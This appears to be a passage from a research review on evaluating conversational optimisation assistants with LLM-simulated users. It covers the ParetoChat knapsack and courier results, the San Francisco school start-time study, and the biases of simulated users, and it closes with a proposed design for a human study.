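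In the simulation, the language model playing the user isn't given its own utility function. It receives a score for each solution shown to it and uses these scores to choose what to ask for next. It is instructed to explore widely at first and then concentrate on promising areas, with at most 15 requests. This imitates a person who finds out what they want by looking at options, although the score is far more precise than anyone's sense of their own satisfaction.

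Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with a reference-point method and NIMBUS on two kinds of problem. In a knapsack problem, the solver chooses items that fit within a weight limit, and each item contributes to two, three or four objectives. In a set-partitioning problem, it chooses groups so that every element belongs to exactly one group, while minimizing two objectives. The fronts contained between 62 and 4,928 solutions on average. Ceyhan ran each method on each type of problem 30 times with linear utility and 30 times with nonlinear utility.

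The main measure is the utility lost, as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst solutions on the front. In the running example, choosing A would lose (6 − 5.5)/(6 − 4.5), or 33%.

| Problem | Utility | ParetoChat | Reference points | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Linear | 0.84% | 2.82% | 0.96% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Linear | 4.15% | 1.60% | 6.36% |
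| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Linear | 6.46% | 1.58% | 6.18% |
| Set partitioning | Linear | 0.43% | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Nonlinear | 0.71% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Nonlinear | 3.29% | 0.71% | 1.53% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Nonlinear | 3.42% | 1.21% | 2.54% |
| Set partitioning | Nonlinear | 1.12% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

With linear utility, ParetoChat found the best solution in 41 of 120 runs, about as often as the reference-point method (47) and NIMBUS (42). With nonlinear utility, it did so in 29, compared with 56 for the reference-point method and 38 for NIMBUS.

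The user had to look at fewer solutions with ParetoChat than with the other two methods, but the number of requests was similar, at six to nine for all three. ParetoChat returns one solution per request, whereas the others can return several, so the smaller number of solutions doesn't show that its questions are better. It also took about four to five minutes of computing per session, compared with less than a minute and a half for the others.

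Some of the lost utility came from the simulated user stopping early. When Ceyhan told it to make at least 15 requests, the loss with linear utility fell from 4.15% to 1.7% on the three-objective problems, and the number of runs that found the best solution rose from one to nine. On the four-objective problems, the loss fell from 6.46% to 3.6%. The user looked at about 11 solutions instead of about six. A single sentence in the simulated user's instructions therefore greatly affected how well ParetoChat appeared to perform, and it is unknown how long a real user would persist.

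### Translation errors in the courier case

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from two cities, where the company had to assign 349 and 449 orders to couriers. The objectives were to minimise delivery delay, pickup delay and the time couriers spend travelling to pickups. The company's software accepts only weighted sums and strict priorities.

Some requests worked well. After seeing one solution with a delivery delay of 144 minutes and a pickup time of 381, and another with 368 and 286, the user asked for something in between and got 177 and 329. But in the second city, the user had to ask four times for the lowest possible delivery delay:

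| Request | Setting | Delivery delay | Pickup time | Pickup delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weight of 0.8 on delivery delay | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Reduce it further; what is the minimum? | The same | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| The same request again | Weight of 0.9 | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Minimise it by the lexicographic method | Strict priority | 285 | 668 | 10 |

ParetoChat used a strict priority only after the user named the technical method for it. Even then, the result had a longer pickup delay than the previous one and no improvement elsewhere. This can happen because the company's solver doesn't guarantee the best solution.

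The simulation's scores don't show such errors, because a score can be low whether ParetoChat misunderstood a sensible request or correctly followed a bad one. Ceyhan found the errors by comparing the requests with the settings.

### Language models with jobs and children

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) simulates users with more specific roles: parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators who discuss school start times with an AI assistant. The assistant has to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules.

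Each user's utility depends on when one particular school starts and on whether the number of students starting at the same time and the average change from current times each stay below a limit. Unlike Ceyhan's user, the language model has this function in its instructions, but it has to express it as a person would, for example by saying that early mornings are hard for the family. Drossman and colleagues combined 109 utility functions with vague or precise ways of speaking and two kinds of feedback on each schedule to make 436 users, who each talked to eight versions of the assistant. The 3,488 conversations cost $800, about 23 cents each.

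The table shows results for the best-designed assistant. A score of 1 means that the user got the highest utility possible.

| Setting | Average score | Users who got a best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Default schedule | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One request | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| One request that includes everything relevant | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Drossman and colleagues conclude that testing an assistant on single requests badly underestimates it. However, a conversation gives the assistant about six attempts, and only the best schedule counts. If six attempts were independent and each had a 16.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since repeating a request would probably produce much the same schedule, so the users' feedback must have helped. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that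 of having more attempts.

The comparison between assistants is more convincing, because they all had full conversations. A general chatbot that wrote its own code found a best schedule for 31.4% of users. Adding instructions about the problem raised this to 50.2%, displaying the solver's output as a readable schedule raised it to 54.8%, and replacing free-form code with four fixed tools raised it to 65.1%. The tools prevented errors that users couldn't see. In one conversation, an assistant that wrote code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant broke the rule that every school must have one.

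### Where simulated users mislead

A test can favour a method if the simulated user shares the method's assumptions. If the user's mistakes follow the logistic model and the method assumes exactly that model, the test doesn't show how well the method works when the model is wrong. In Ceyhan's test, the nonlinear utility function measures squared distance from the ideal point. The reference-point method starts its search there, and Ceyhan suggests that it and NIMBUS may have benefited from the function's shape. On the two-objective knapsack problems, ParetoChat was the best of the three methods with linear utility and the worst with nonlinear utility, so testing with only one kind of user would have been misleading about which method is best.

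Simulated users can also answer questions that people find impossible. They compare two options on nine objectives as easily as on two, and they never reply that they can't decide. Counting the questions a method asks ignores how difficult they are, so these tests favour methods that ask few but difficult questions.

Researchers seldom model fatigue, although it could change which method wins. Suppose a person's error rate is 5% on the first question and rises by one percentage point with each later question. An answer with error rate e provides at most 1 − H(e) bits of information, where H is the binary entropy function. The first ten answers then provide up to 5.5 bits, but answers 31 to 40 provide at most 0.35 bits. A simulated user with a constant error rate of 5% would provide up to 7.1 bits in answers 31 to 40, so the simulation would greatly overstate the value of a long session.

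Simulating users with language models introduces other problems. Ceyhan used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the user and for ParetoChat, and Drossman and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both sides in their main experiments. The two sides may therefore agree on what "balanced" means more often than two people would. Ceyhan's simulated user also had a guide to phrasing requests, and Drossman's had a tool that showed when they had reached the highest possible utility. Real users have no such signal, so they may stop too early or keep searching for a better option that doesn't exist.

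### Studies with people

The human studies of elicitation formats have been small. Zintgraf and colleagues studied 50 online workers and two experts, and Chen and colleagues studied 21 workers and one expert. In both studies, the participants' true utility functions were unknown. Zintgraf and colleagues gave participants a persona, which made regret measurable but partly tested how well people follow a description. Chen and colleagues instead compared their expert's treatment plans with approved ones.

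Ceyhan bases his measures on a 2024 study in which Afsar and co-authors tested interactive methods with human users and compared them on properties such as mental effort and how well the methods captured preferences. Ceyhan instead measures effort by the number of solutions inspected, so a confusing solution would count as no more tiring than a clear one.

Ceyhan also discusses a 1997 paper by Korhonen and Wallenius, who drew on experiments and practical experience. They reported that users return to options they had rejected and often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired. The final choice can also depend on where the search began. A simulated user with a fixed utility function doesn't behave in these ways unless someone programs it to.

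People may also care about how a decision is made, as well as its outcome. Drossman and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to change school times in Boston, which failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers gave those affected interactive tools to explore the trade-offs themselves. A utility function over schedules can't represent whether people chose a schedule or had it imposed on them.

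Direct checks of simulated users against people seem to be rare, and their results are mixed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, information gain had an advantage with both simulated users and people. In Zintgraf's work, ranking had an advantage in simulations but did not with people. The simulations counted queries, while the people had a time limit, so the results may have differed because the simulations left out how long a ranking takes. Drossman and colleagues cite research in which language models convincingly imitated people, but they don't report comparing their simulated parents and principals with real ones.

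Matching a person's answers is a poor test of realism on its own. In the study of repeated chatbot comparisons, people agreed with their own earlier answers 68% of the time, which implies an error rate of 20%. A simulated user that always gave the person's true preference would match 80% of their answers, while a more realistic one that made random mistakes 20% of the time would match only 68%. A better check is whether the simulated user makes mistakes on the same kinds of question as people do, and whether it ranks the methods in the same order.

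### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would begin with several kinds of simulated user, including one whose utility the method can't represent and one who gets tired. It would report results for each kind separately, since an average can hide complete failure for some users. It would also give every method the same limit on the user's time.

People would then use the methods to make a decision that matters to them. Each person would try two methods, with half the people starting with one and half with the other. They would then choose between the two resulting options without knowing which method produced which. This comparison needs no utility function. They would choose again a week later, in case the first choice reflected a passing mood.

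The number of participants should depend on the size of the difference that matters. If 70% of people would prefer one method's result, about 50 participants give an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If 60% would, it takes about 190. These totals exclude people who get the same option from both methods, but a study should still report how many there were, because this shows how often the choice of method makes no difference.

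The report would also give the time each person spent, how many gave up, and how often they contradicted themselves on repeated questions. It would state which method the simulations had predicted would perform best, and publish the questions and answers so other researchers could find where the simulated users were inaccurate.
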